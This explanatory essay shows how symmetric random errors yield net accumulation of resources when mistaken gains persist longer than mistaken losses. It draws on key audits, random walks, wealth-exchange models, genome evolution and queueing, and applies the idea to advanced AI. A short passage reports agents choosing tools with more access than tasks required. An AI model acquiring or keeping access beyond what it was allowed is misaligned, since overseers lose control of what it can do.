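# How symmetric random errors turn into net resource accumulation when gains last longer than losses

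## The question and the ideas it needs

An actor can make mistakes with its resources by taking or keeping something it should not have, or by giving up something it should have kept. When gains last longer than losses, the actor ends up with more, even if it does not want more and the two kinds of mistake are equally common and equally large. If gains and losses lasted equally long, such mistakes should cancel and leave the actor's holdings roughly unchanged. Versions of this effect occur in physics, evolution and the growth of institutions, and it now bears on a dispute about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will fail.

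Suppose an office borrows door keys from its building's management when a project starts and should return them when the project ends. The clerk in charge makes exactly one mistake a week, and is equally likely to forget to return a key that nobody in the office needs any more or to return one that a colleague still needs. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the clerk wrongly keeps about 25 keys and wrongly returns about 25.

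A colleague whose key was returned by mistake finds the door locked, complains, and has the key again by the afternoon. A surplus key stays on its hook because nobody needs it or looks for it. By the end of the year, the wrong returns have all been corrected, but the office still has the 25 keys it wrongly kept. It can open doors it shouldn't be able to open, although nobody there wanted an extra key.

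Surplus keys do go unnoticed for a long time in real institutions. For *Building Access Security* (2020), internal auditors at the University of Texas at Austin compared the list of active key holders in 30 high-risk areas with staff records and found that 73% of the people listed no longer had an active university ID. Those people accounted for 26,158 unreturned room and office keys and 1,345 master keys of various grades. Some entries for supposedly active holders went back to 1934. The auditors also called the key records inaccurate, and some departing employees had handed their keys to their successors, so former employees did not still have all of the unreturned keys.

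The audit supports only half of the example, though. It shows that surplus keys, or at least the records of them, can last for decades, but the auditors did not count keys that people returned too early or measure how soon those people got them back. The university had also set no consequences for failing to return a key, which probably made non-return much more common than early return. The example of the office is simplified to one slip a week, equally likely to be a gain or a loss. This makes it useful because gains and losses differ only in how long they last.

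### Random errors, random walks and drift

An *acquisition* is an action that adds to an actor's resources, and a *relinquishment* is one that gives some up. Keys stand for any resource, such as money, staff or access rights. Wrongly keeping a key counts as a mistaken acquisition because it leaves the office with one more key than it should have (+1). Wrongly returning one is a mistaken relinquishment (−1).

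Both slips are *random errors*. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random measurement error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the same measurement. The usual assumption is that it averages zero, and any remaining error is systematic. A kitchen scale that shows 101, 99, 102 and 98 grams for a 100-gram weight has random errors of +1, −1, +2 and −2 grams. If it showed 104, 102, 105 and 101 grams instead, it would have the same random errors plus a systematic error of 3 grams.

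The zero average describes errors at the moment they occur. That is enough for a kitchen scale, where one reading doesn't affect the next, but not for keys, because this week's stock starts from last week's.

A quantity follows a *random walk* if it changes by an independent random amount each period, starting from where the last period left it. The lecture notes *Random walk* describe the simplest kind, which starts at 0 and at each step goes up by one with probability $p$ or down by one with probability $q = 1 - p$. It is a *fair walk* when both probabilities are ½. If nobody ever corrected a slip of either kind, the office's surplus would follow a fair walk, going up or down by one key each week.

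The average and the variance describe where a walk is likely to be after a given number of steps. The *average* is the mean position over many repetitions, here many identical offices running for the same number of weeks. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the deviation in keys. After $n$ steps the average is $n(p - q)$ and the variance is $4pqn$. After 50 weeks, fair offices have an average surplus of 0 and a variance of 50, so a typical office is about 7 keys over or under the correct number. One may be 8 over and another 6 under.

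*Drift* is the average change per step. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, introduces the idea with the example of someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery and then spends an average of $10,000 a day. The money lasts exactly 100 days on average, even if the spending is erratic, some days bring casino winnings, and one day's gambling depends on how the previous day went. This holds as long as the expected loss is $10,000 each day, whatever has happened so far, and the last day's spending doesn't push the balance below zero.

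A fair walk has a drift of ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0. In the key office, where a wrong return is corrected by the afternoon, the drift from one Friday to the next is ½ × (+1) + ½ × 0, or half a key a week. By Kötzing's division, the office reaches a surplus of 20 keys after 20 ÷ ½ = 40 weeks on average. The clerk's slips are as random as before, and the drift comes only from correcting the wrong returns.

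### Frequency, size and persistence

Calling errors "symmetric" is ambiguous because mistaken acquisitions and relinquishments can match in frequency, size or how long their effects last. They can match in one of these without matching in the others. The table shows four versions of the office, each with 50 slips over 50 weeks.

| What differs | Keys wrongly kept | Keys wrongly returned | What happens afterwards | Average surplus |
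|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 slips of 1 key | 25 slips of 1 key | Nobody corrects anything | 0 |
| Frequency | 30 slips of 1 key | 20 slips of 1 key | Nobody corrects anything | +10 |
| Size | 25 slips of 2 keys | 25 slips of 1 key | Nobody corrects anything | +25 |
| Persistence | 25 slips of 1 key | 25 slips of 1 key | Colleagues reverse wrong returns the same day | +25 |

A list of the slips makes unequal frequency and size easy to spot, but it doesn't show unequal persistence. For example, the offices in the top and bottom rows both have 25 single-key slips in each direction. From here on, *symmetric errors* means mistaken acquisitions and relinquishments that are equally frequent and equally large, whether or not they are equally persistent.

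*Persistence* is how long the effect of an error lasts or, when more useful, the chance that nobody ever undoes it. A wrong return in the key office lasts a few hours and has no chance of becoming permanent. A wrongly kept key stays until somebody counts the keys, or permanently if nobody does. If the building's management counts them every January and collects the surplus, a key wrongly kept in a random week stays for about six months on average.

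The growth comes only from the difference in how long the two kinds of error last. An office that catches every error within the day, in both directions, ends the year with no surplus on average, and so does an office that never catches any. The careful office is almost exactly on target every evening, while the careless one is typically 7 keys over or under by December. Correcting more errors can make matters worse. If the careless office starts to fix its shortages but still ignores its surpluses, its average surplus rises from zero to 25 keys.

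How long an error lasts depends at least as much on its surroundings as on the error. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how bad design induces error and harm, likewise emphasizes that an error need not do harm, beyond the delay, if someone notices and repairs it fast enough, and that the trouble comes from consequences nobody repairs. For example, people discover a missing key when they reach a locked door, but nothing comparable reveals a surplus key, so an institution has to create a check for surplus keys and keep using it.

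The University of Texas at El Paso required its key shop to send every department a yearly list of the people with access, so that the department could confirm that each still needed it. The university's audit report, *University Key Shop* (2018), found that the shop had sent these lists only when someone asked. Of 43 key holders whom the auditors checked, three had left the university, and two of those had not worked there since 2012. The auditors picked the sample by judgement, so this proportion can't be used to estimate the rate across campus. But the case shows how surplus access can persist despite a rule against it, because nobody loses access when the shop skips the yearly list.

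Noticing an error is not always enough to correct it either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives an example from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools. Agents that write software tended to miss their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed them. Agents that operate a computer noticed their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. So how long an error lasts depends on whether anyone or anything detects it and whether a repair is available.

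### Hoarding and directional bias

The most familiar alternative explanation for a growing stock of keys is that somebody wants them. A clerk might hoard them in case a spare is useful one day. If management collected all the surplus keys, a hoarder would try to get them back and would have a reason to hide them before the next count. The careless clerk would do neither. That office would keep gaining half a key a week, so a monthly count would usually find about two surplus keys.

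The other explanation is *directional bias*, a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other. In a random walk, this means $p$ is larger than $q$. Suppose a clerk wrongly keeps three keys for every one wrongly returned, in an office where nobody corrects errors. The drift is ¾ − ¼ = ½ key a week, the same as in the original key office, and after 50 weeks both offices hold 25 surplus keys on average. Someone who counts only the keys in one office can hardly tell which kind it is. (Results would vary more among biased offices, with a standard deviation of about 6 keys against 3.5, but seeing that would take many offices.) A log of the errors quickly distinguishes the two, because the biased clerk wrongly keeps roughly 37 keys and wrongly returns 13, while the other clerk makes about 25 errors of each kind.

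The remedy depends on the cause. Teaching the biased clerk to err evenly would stop the drift. The original clerk already errs evenly, so the office needs to make fewer errors overall or find surplus keys sooner.

The two causes can also work against each other, so resources can accumulate even when errors are strongly biased towards giving them up. For example, a clerk might wrongly return four keys and wrongly keep one every five weeks. If colleagues reverse every wrong return the same day, the stock still grows by one key in that time.

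Counting an AI agent's errors in one direction is not enough to establish a directional bias. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with different levels of access. Of the 11 agents tested, 6 chose a tool with more access than the task required in over 30% of cases. This probably reflects a directional bias, but establishing one would also require knowing how often the same agents chose too little access. The figure also doesn't measure persistence, which here means how long the agents kept the excess access.

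### Why the question arises for AI

A long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a system with the wrong goal would deliberately gather power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thought it more likely that a system would pursue no consistent goal and that its failures would resemble industrial accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this measurable by splitting a model's error into squared bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. *Error incoherence* is the share that comes from variance, so a model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error incoherence of 0.75. They found that this share rises as models reason and act for longer. Error incoherence measures only how consistent the errors are between runs, and one of the paper's authors, replying to the critique *Anthropic's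 hot mess paper overstates its case*, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. It does not measure how long the effect of each error lasts, and Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the real world are often irreversible. If a system errs at random, sometimes taking money or access it should not have and sometimes giving up what it needs, its gains and losses therefore need not cancel. The clerk's weekly slips are pure variance, and the office still ends the year with an average of 25 keys too many.

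## When random gains and losses cancel, and what "cancel" means

If nobody in the key office corrects anything, its surplus follows a fair walk. The clerk's errors then cancel in the average surplus over many such offices and in the average error per week, but they usually do not cancel in the number of keys on any one office's hooks.

Each week, a surplus of $S$ keys becomes either $S + 1$ or $S - 1$. The average of $(S + 1)^2$ and $(S - 1)^2$ is $S^2 + 1$, so each week adds 1 to the variance, and the typical distance from zero after $n$ weeks is $\sqrt{n}$. The table covers up to 10,000 weeks, or 200 working years, which is much longer than a clerk's career.

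| Weeks | Average surplus | Typical distance from the correct number | Typical error per week | Chance of having exactly the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 keys | 0.1 key | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 keys | 0.01 key | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 keys | 0.001 key | 0.08% |

After 10,000 weeks the standard deviation of the total is 100 keys, and about 95% of offices are between 196 keys under and 196 over. The total matters more here than the weekly average, because an office needs actual keys to open its locks. The standard deviation of the weekly average is only 0.01 keys, and it keeps shrinking because the number of weeks grows faster than its square root.

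Later losses don't make up for earlier gains, although people often take the shrinking weekly average to mean that they do. An office that is 30 keys over today should expect to be 30 keys over next year as well. The weekly average shrinks because the same surplus is spread over more weeks.

### Stopping while ahead

Mathematicians call a process a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. The fair walk is the simplest case. An office with 30 surplus keys is equally likely to have 31 or 29 next week, so the expected number is still 30. The steps can also vary in size. The clerk could misplace one key this week and five the next, or handle more keys when the hooks are full, as long as the expected gain equals the expected loss each time.

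An actor with a deadline can't profit on average from fair steps by choosing when to stop. Suppose the office stops borrowing and returning keys as soon as it is one key over, or after three weeks at the latest. It has a ½ chance of being one key over after the first week, and a ⅛ chance of first getting there in the third week by going down, up and up. So it finishes one key ahead in five cases out of eight. In two of the other three cases it finishes one key short, and in the last it finishes three keys short. The five keys gained equal the five keys lost, so the average is zero.

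The *optional stopping theorem* generalises this. If a stopping rule uses only what has already happened, a martingale's expected value at the stop equals its starting value, provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

- There is a fixed date by which the process must stop.
- The expected time until the stop is finite, and the average size of the next step never exceeds some fixed limit.
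- Holdings stay between fixed limits until the stop.

Real actors nearly always meet one of the conditions, since a building contains only so many keys and an office doesn't last for ever.

Without such limits the theorem fails. Suppose the office may run up any shortage and waits as long as it takes to be one key over. A fair walk eventually reaches +1 with probability 1, so this office always finishes a key ahead, although it started at zero and every step was fair. The expected waiting time, however, is infinite. With a deadline of 10,000 weeks, about 99.2% of offices reach +1 and stop. The other 0.8% are on average about 124 keys short at the deadline, which exactly offsets the one-key gains of the rest.

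The same trick in gambling is to double the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all earlier losses plus one unit, so with unlimited credit and time the gambler always wins. A gambler whose credit covers ten losses in a row can lose at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units. That gambler wins one unit with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 units with probability 1/1,024, so the average gain is again zero.

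None of this applies to the office whose colleagues bring back every wrongly returned key. Its surplus drifts upwards, so it is not a martingale, and the theorem does not limit the office's expected gain.

### What a rising record can prove

In practice, an auditor usually sees one office rather than thousands of identical ones, and may have to judge from a graph of its surplus whether there is drift. Intuition is unreliable for this because most people wrongly expect a fair walk to cross its starting level often and to spend about half its time on each side.

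According to the *arcsine law*, the chance that a long fair walk spends at most a share $x$ of its time above its starting level is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}.$$

For $x = 0.1$ this is about 20%. The chance of spending at least 90% of the time above the start is the same, so about two in five fair walks spend at least 90% of their time on one side. Only about 6% spend between 45% and 55% of the time above the start, close to the even split that people expect.

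The same formula gives the distribution of the last visit to the starting level. In half of all fair walks, that visit falls in the first half of the record. Half of the offices with a record of 10,000 weeks therefore spend at least the last 5,000 entirely above or below the correct number. The formula also gives the distribution of the date of the highest point, which falls in the last tenth of the record for about one walk in five. Even when clerks' errors are perfectly fair, we should therefore regularly find offices that have had too many keys for decades and have just reached a new high.

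The size of the surplus is better evidence of drift than its duration. Drift grows in proportion to the number of weeks, while the typical distance of a fair walk from its starting point grows only with the square root of that number. A drift of half a key a week stands out within a year, but a drift of one key in 100 weeks would take about 40,000 weeks to reach twice the typical distance. An auditor who suspects a drift that small would do better to follow individual slips and see which ones somebody reversed.

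Even a large surplus can mislead the auditor who chose the office because of it. Among 1,000 independent fair walkers, the luckiest ends on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the start. That is about 324 keys after 10,000 steps. After one year of 50 weeks it is 22 or 23 keys, almost as many as the average of 25 in offices where colleagues reverse every wrong return. Tested by itself, the luckiest office looks like a one-in-a-thousand event, but about one such event is expected among 1,000 offices. The unluckiest office will end about as far below the start, and the average over all 1,000 will be close to zero, as long as the auditor counts the unlucky offices too.

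### Errors in proportion to holdings

So far, every slip has moved one key, no matter how many the office held. Other errors scale with what the actor already has. A mistaken budget increase is often a percentage of the old budget, and a bad investment loses a share of the money in it. The meaning of "symmetric" is less clear for errors like these.

A fund starts with $1,000 and gains or loses 10% at each step with equal probability. The possible gain and loss at each step are the same number of dollars, so the errors are symmetric and the fund is a martingale. Its average stays at $1,000. But a gain followed by a loss takes it to $1,100 and then $990, and a loss followed by a gain takes it to $900 and then $990, so the fund loses 1% with each such pair. The median fund, the one in the middle if many funds are ranked by size, has 500 gains and 500 losses after 1,000 steps and holds $1,000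 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about $6.60.

One could instead call the errors symmetric when a loss exactly undoes a gain, so that the fund grows by a factor of 1.1 or shrinks by the same factor. The median then stays at $1,000. But the first gain would be $100 and the first loss about $91, so the average rises by about 0.45% a step.

| Each error, starting from $1,000 | Average after 1,000 errors | Median after 1,000 errors | Share of funds above $1,000 |
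|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or subtracts $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 49% |
| Adds or subtracts 10% | $1,000 | $6.60 | 5% |
| Multiplies or divides by 1.1 | about $93,000 | $1,000 | 49% |

The average and the median can differ this much because a few funds do extraordinarily well. In the version with gains and losses of 10%, fewer than one fund in 1,000 has 550 gains or more. These funds end with at least 150 times their starting money and together hold about half of the money in all the funds.

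So whether proportional errors "cancel" depends on whose holdings are in question. The average is the right figure for estimating the total holdings of a large population, but it is a poor guide to the holdings of one actor chosen at random, which will most likely shrink in the second row of the table. A claim that random errors make "actors" richer or poorer needs to specify whether it is about the population's total or an individual actor's holdings.

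### The dispute over time averages

Physicists call a quantity *ergodic* if its average over a long time in one system equals its average over many copies of the system at one moment. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) argued that economists wrongly treat wealth as ergodic. His example is a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round.

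Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, work through the first two rounds. A player who starts with 100 ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The average is above 110, but only one of the four outcomes is better than not playing. They also describe an experiment in which software agents learned by trial and error how much of their wealth to stake. The agents learned to lose less than a player who stakes everything, but still finished with less than they started with.

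A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth on each toss gains 12.5% or loses 10%, so a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.0125. The typical player's wealth shrinks if they stake more than half of it on each toss. The coin and the odds are the same in both cases, so the size of the steps in a proportional process can decide whether a typical actor gains or loses.

Peters's remedy is to judge a gamble by the growth it produces over time. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, had already proposed this as a replacement for expected utility theory, the standard economic account, in which a person assigns a value, or utility, to each outcome and weights it by its probability. Under their proposal, growth should be measured in dollars if gains and losses are fixed amounts, and in the logarithm of dollars if they are percentages of wealth.

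Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied sharply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory assumes nothing about ergodicity, because it ranks probability distributions and applies just as well to a choice somebody makes once. They also gave a case in which choosing by growth rate seems to lead to a bad decision. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Nearly everyone would choose B, because it turns the $10,000 into $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, even though the tiny chance of disaster gives it a much worse average growth rate than A.

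The example works because there are only three rounds. Over many tens of thousands of rounds, the disaster would almost certainly happen, and B would be as bad as its growth rate suggests. A long-run growth rate can therefore be a poor guide to a short run, which is a problem for Peters if he wants a general rule for decisions.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, showed how far the two approaches agree in a standard investment problem. If stocks return 6% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and a safe account pays 2%, maximising growth means putting all the money into stocks. Expected utility theory gives the same answer for an investor with logarithmic utility, and recommends half as much in stocks for one who is twice as averse to risk. Toda calls Peters's programme pseudoscience on the grounds that it has produced few testable predictions.

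Peters does point to one test, in which neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave people about $150 and had them choose 312 times between gambles for fixed amounts and 312 times between gambles for percentages of their money. People were more cautious with percentages, as Peters would predict. Doctor and his co-authors objected that the experimenters carried out only ten of the rounds, chosen at random, and that percentages are harder to work out, which could by itself make people cautious.

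The two sides disagree about how people do and should choose, but both can accept the arithmetic of the coin toss. That arithmetic is the part relevant to accumulation, because it means the expected value of an actor's holdings can rise while nearly every actor loses.

### The yard-sale model

In the examples above, each fund gained or lost by itself. When one actor's gains are another's losses, fair errors can leave one actor with nearly everything. *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (Chakraborti, 2002) simulated 1,000 traders who met in random pairs. In each trade, both put up as much money as the poorer of the two owned, then split the pot at random. After 15 million trades, or about 30,000 per trader, more than 99% of the traders had nothing, although the total amount of money had not changed.

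The name *yard-sale model* comes from a popular article Brian Hayes published the same year (Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq, 2014, *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model*). In the usual version, two people trade, and a fair coin decides which of them overpays by some fraction of what the poorer one owns. Neither is cleverer or greedier, and on average neither gains from the trade.

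Losses are harder to recover because the stakes shrink along with the losing trader's wealth. The Pudding (2022), a publication of visual essays, gives the example of a player who has $1,000 and bets 20% each time. After losing $200, the player can bet only $160, so a win brings the total back to $960. The richer party risks the same sum, but that sum is a smaller share of its wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) attributes the resulting concentration of wealth to a subtle bias in favour of the wealthy. The word "bias" is confusing here, because rich and poor win equally often and win equal sums, which leaves every trader's expected wealth unchanged.

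The outcome depends heavily on how the stake is set. If it is a fraction of the *loser's* wealth, a poor trader loses little and can win a lot, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out, so the poor can climb back. Hayes noted that nobody in such an economy would willingly trade with a poorer person, and called it the theft-and-fraud model. Under the yard-sale rule, neither party has a reason to refuse, which is partly why the result is disturbing.

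Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one trader ends up with everything. It uses the sum of the squares of all the traders' holdings. Suppose two traders own 60 and 40, so the sum is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200, and the stake is 10. If the richer one wins, they own 70 and 30, and the sum is 5,800. If the poorer one wins, they own 50 each, and the sum is 5,000. The average of the two results is 5,400, which is 200 more than before, or twice the square of the stake. Every fair trade raises the expected sum in this way. But the sum can't exceed the square of all the money in the economy, 10,000 in this case, so the expected increases must shrink toward zero, and the stakes must shrink with them. That happens only if the poorer member of every pair ends up with nothing, which means that one trader owns it all.

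A trader's chance of ending up with all the money equals the trader's starting share, because that share is a martingale (its expected value never changes) and it ends at either 0 or 1. Each of 1,000 equal traders has a 0.1% chance, and a trader who starts with 30% of the money has a 30% chance. Börgers and Greengard note that being cautious by always risking smaller fractions does not change these odds.

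Symmetric errors can leave one actor owning nearly everything, even though no actor sought that and the errors weren't biased in its favour. So the existence of a dominant holder isn't proof of ambition or of a directional bias. But an actor picked in advance has an expected gain of zero, and if it starts with less than half of the total, it will probably end with nothing.

The model greatly simplifies a real economy, and its extreme outcome depends on who can trade with whom. In *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases*, Börgers and Greengard (2024) examined economies in which only some pairs of people trade. Several traders stay rich in these economies, while the people they trade with lose everything. Three simulations on the same network ended with two, three and four wealthy traders. Wealth also concentrates in some versions that give the poorer trader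 slightly better odds.

Redistribution works better. If everyone pays 1% of their wealth at each step and receives an equal share of the proceeds, nobody can fall below 1% of the average wealth, and no single trader can end up with everything. Any tax rate above zero has this effect. But if the rich also have better odds in each trade, a very low rate can still leave a tiny group with a large part of the total. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes a critical rate of redistribution in models of this kind, at which wealth changes from concentrated to dispersed.

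## What unequal persistence does to symmetric errors

Most actors are less extreme than the original key office, because other people discover some of their mistaken gains and some of their mistaken losses are permanent. Let $a$ be the chance that a mistaken acquisition *survives*, meaning that nobody ever undoes it, and let $b$ be the same chance for a mistaken relinquishment. The original office has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, while the careless office, where nobody corrects anything, has $a = b = 1$.

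When errors are symmetric, each one has a ½ chance of being an acquisition. It therefore adds one unit permanently with probability $a/2$, subtracts one permanently with probability $b/2$, and otherwise leaves no trace. The drift per error is

$$\frac{a - b}{2}.$$

Suppose that 90% of mistaken acquisitions last and 50% of mistaken relinquishments do. Of 1,000 errors of one unit each, about 500 are acquisitions, of which 450 last, and 500 are relinquishments, of which 250 last. The actor ends up about 200 units ahead.

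The drift depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. An actor with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$ also gains about 200 units, although far fewer of its errors persist. If a supervisor in the first example catches half of the gains and half of the losses that would otherwise persist, the net gain falls from 200 to 100. If the supervisor catches half of those losses but none of the gains, the net gain rises to 325.

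### How many errors it takes for the drift to show

The gain of 200 units is an average, and individual actors will end up above or below it. A surviving error changes holdings by one unit in either direction, so the average squared change per error is $(a + b)/2$. Subtracting the square of the drift gives the variance per error:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the variance per error is 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66. After 1,000 errors, the total variance is 660 and the standard deviation is about 26. The expected net gain is 200, so an actor would end with no gain only if the result fell nearly eight standard deviations below the mean.

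Luck matters more over a short record. The accumulated drift equals one standard deviation after about 17 errors, which is the variance per error divided by the square of the drift per error (0.66 ÷ 0.04). By then, roughly one actor in five still has no more than it started with. After 66 errors, the accumulated drift is twice the standard deviation, and only about 3% of actors have gained nothing.

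A small difference in persistence takes much longer to show. With $a = 0.52$ and $b = 0.48$, the drift is 0.02 per error and the variance is about 0.5, so the accumulated drift matches the noise after about 1,250 errors. That would take 25 working years for a clerk who makes one slip a week, but less than two days for a computer system that makes 1,000 errors a day.

These figures assume that each error survives or disappears independently. In practice, one decision often settles many errors at once, as when an auditor goes through a whole department. Suppose errors come in batches of ten of the same kind, and each batch survives or disappears as a whole. The average gain stays the same, but in the first example it now takes about 165 errors, instead of 17, for the drift to match the noise.

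Dependence of this kind has already distorted measurements of persistence. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared how long code from AI agents and from humans stays unchanged after a software project accepts it. Lines in the same project often change together. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks, was modified sooner than human code. When they accounted for the dependence, only 3 did, which is no more than chance would produce.

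### When a directional bias cancels the drift

Errors need not be equally frequent or equally large. If an actor makes $f_+$ mistaken acquisitions and $f_-$ mistaken relinquishments a month, and those that survive have average sizes $s_+$ and $s_-$, its drift per month is

$$f_+\, s_+\, a \;-\; f_-\, s_-\, b.$$

The sizes have to be those of the surviving errors because people probably notice large mistakes more readily than small ones, which would make the average surviving error smaller than the average error.

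Gains and losses cancel on average exactly when frequency × size × survival is the same for both. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, an actor breaks even if it makes nine mistaken relinquishments for every five mistaken acquisitions of equal size, since 9 × 0.5 = 5 × 0.9. It also breaks even if the two are equally frequent but its relinquishments are 1.8 times as large.

Evolutionary biologists use the same multiplication. In origin-fixation models, a type of genetic change accumulates at the rate at which mutation introduces it times the chance that it then spreads through the whole population. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bias at one step therefore multiplies a bias at the other. It describes an experiment in which bacteria evolved resistance to an antibiotic. Mutation rates differed 30-fold among the resistant variants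 for which they were known, while the estimated chance of spreading differed only about twofold. As the multiplication implies, the mutation rates mattered more, and the two most common outcomes had only middling fitness.

The biases can also oppose each other. *Constructive neutral evolution* gives the example of a gene whose parts are slightly out of order, where one possible mutation would reduce the scrambling and four would increase it. According to the paper, a bias in which mutations spread could offset this imbalance. To offset it exactly, each mutation that increases scrambling would have to spread a quarter as often as the one that reduces it.

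Multiplying the factors works only while errors don't interfere with one another. In simulations that Cano and colleagues review, the effect of mutation bias was proportional when new mutations were rare and disappeared when they were plentiful. Most of the decline came as new mutations went from one per 100 generations to one per generation. An actor's errors could also interfere, for instance if one complaint leads to a search that uncovers a dozen other mistakes.

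Whole genomes are a less clear case. Deletions outnumber insertions in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, yet their genomes range from fewer than 200 genes to more than 11,000. Kogay, Karamycheva and colleagues (2025), in *The heterogeneous selection landscape of genome evolution in prokaryotes*, cite earlier work proposing that selection for useful new genes can override this bias towards loss. In their own comparison of 791 groups of related genomes, they found signs of such selection in bacteria overall, and signs of selection for small genomes in archaea. They inferred this selection indirectly, from how genome size varies with the strength of selection. Genome size did not correlate significantly with the ratio of genes gained to genes lost.

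A small change in the mix of errors is also enough to upset exact cancellation. The actor that breaks even at nine relinquishments to five acquisitions makes 35.7% of its errors in the direction of gain. If that share were 36%, the actor would gain an average of 0.004 units per error. The accumulated gain would take about 40,000 errors to match the random variation, so most actors could ignore it. But after a million errors, the actor would be about 4,000 units ahead, give or take 800.

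The balance is more robust if survival depends on how much the actor already holds. *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction* (Luiselli, Banse and colleagues, 2025) models a genome in which random duplications and deletions are equally frequent and equally large. A deletion is fatal if it touches any part of a gene, whereas a duplication is fatal only if it copies the start of a gene or lands inside one. For a genome with 2,000 genes and a million coding bases, the paper's formula implies that a duplication is about 11 times as likely as a deletion to be harmless when there are 100,000 noncoding bases, twice as likely when there are a million, and 1.1 times as likely when there are ten million. The advantage shrinks but never disappears, so by itself it would make the genome grow for ever.

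In the model, longer genomes suffer more breaks, so lineages with shorter genomes leave slightly more healthy descendants. Harmless deletions therefore spread more often than harmless duplications, which eventually outweighs the duplications' initial advantage. Growth stops at the length where frequency times size times survival is the same for gains and losses. Genomes above that length shrink back towards it, and a bias towards insertions or deletions shifts the balance point but doesn't remove it. But if the only mutations are insertions and deletions of fewer than 50 bases, nothing favours shorter genomes, and they grow without limit unless deletions are sufficiently more common than insertions. The model roughly reproduces how the noncoding share of the genome varies across 129 species, but this is weak support because the rates of large mutations are mostly unknown and the researchers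 had to assume a value.

### When every gain eventually expires

So far, errors have either lasted forever or left no trace. Many mistakes instead last for a while and then end, as when a licence lapses or the person with surplus access leaves. A mistaken acquisition adds an extra unit that lasts until somebody removes it, and a mistaken relinquishment leaves a gap that lasts until somebody restores what was given up.

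*Little's law* gives the average number of visitors present. It states that

$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the average number present, $\lambda$ (lambda) the number that arrive per unit of time, and $W$ the average time each one stays. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, illustrates it with a supermarket that is open for 16 hours a day. Suppose 800 customers come in and stay for half an hour each. Together they spend 400 hours in the shop, so on average 400 ÷ 16 = 25 of them are there at any moment. Multiplying 50 arrivals an hour by half an hour gives the same number. The law holds because both calculations add up the same customer-hours, by customer in one case and by moment in the other. It doesn't matter whether customers arrive evenly or in what order they leave.

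Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, used the law to work out how long a friend kept his wine. The friend had about 3,000 bottles and drank about 300 a year, so he kept the average bottle for ten years. Wolff planned his own cellar the same way, for 200 bottles a year kept for five years each, but it was too small because he had underestimated how much wine he would drink.

Little shows that the law also holds separately for each class of visitor, so it applies to gains and losses one at a time. If an actor makes $\lambda$ errors of each kind a month, and the effects of gains and losses last $W_+$ and $W_-$ months on average, its average net stock is

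$$\lambda\,(W_+ - W_-).$$

If 10 errors of each kind occur each month, and mistaken gains last 24 months while mistaken losses last half a month, the actor eventually has 240 mistaken gains and 5 mistaken losses in effect at any time. Its holdings level off 235 units above where they should be.

The plateau depends on the difference between the two lifetimes, not their ratio. In this example, gains last 48 times as long as losses. If gains lasted 48 minutes and losses one minute, the ratio would be the same, but the average net stock would be about a hundredth of a unit.

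How quickly holdings reach the plateau depends on how lifetimes vary. If every gain lasts exactly 24 months, the net stock rises by 10 a month after the first fortnight and stops abruptly at the end of the second year. If each gain is equally likely to end at any moment, whatever its age, and the average is still 24 months, the net stock is about 89 after one year, 147 after two and 223 after six. In general, the expected number of gains in force after $t$ months is

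$$\lambda\,E[\min(S, t)],$$

where $S$ is the lifetime of a gain and $E$ stands for the average. Lifetimes longer than $t$ count as $t$, since no gain can yet have lasted longer. Popov (2024), in *On transience of M/G/∞ queues*, derives this for errors that arrive at random times, and shows that the number in force then has a variance equal to its average.

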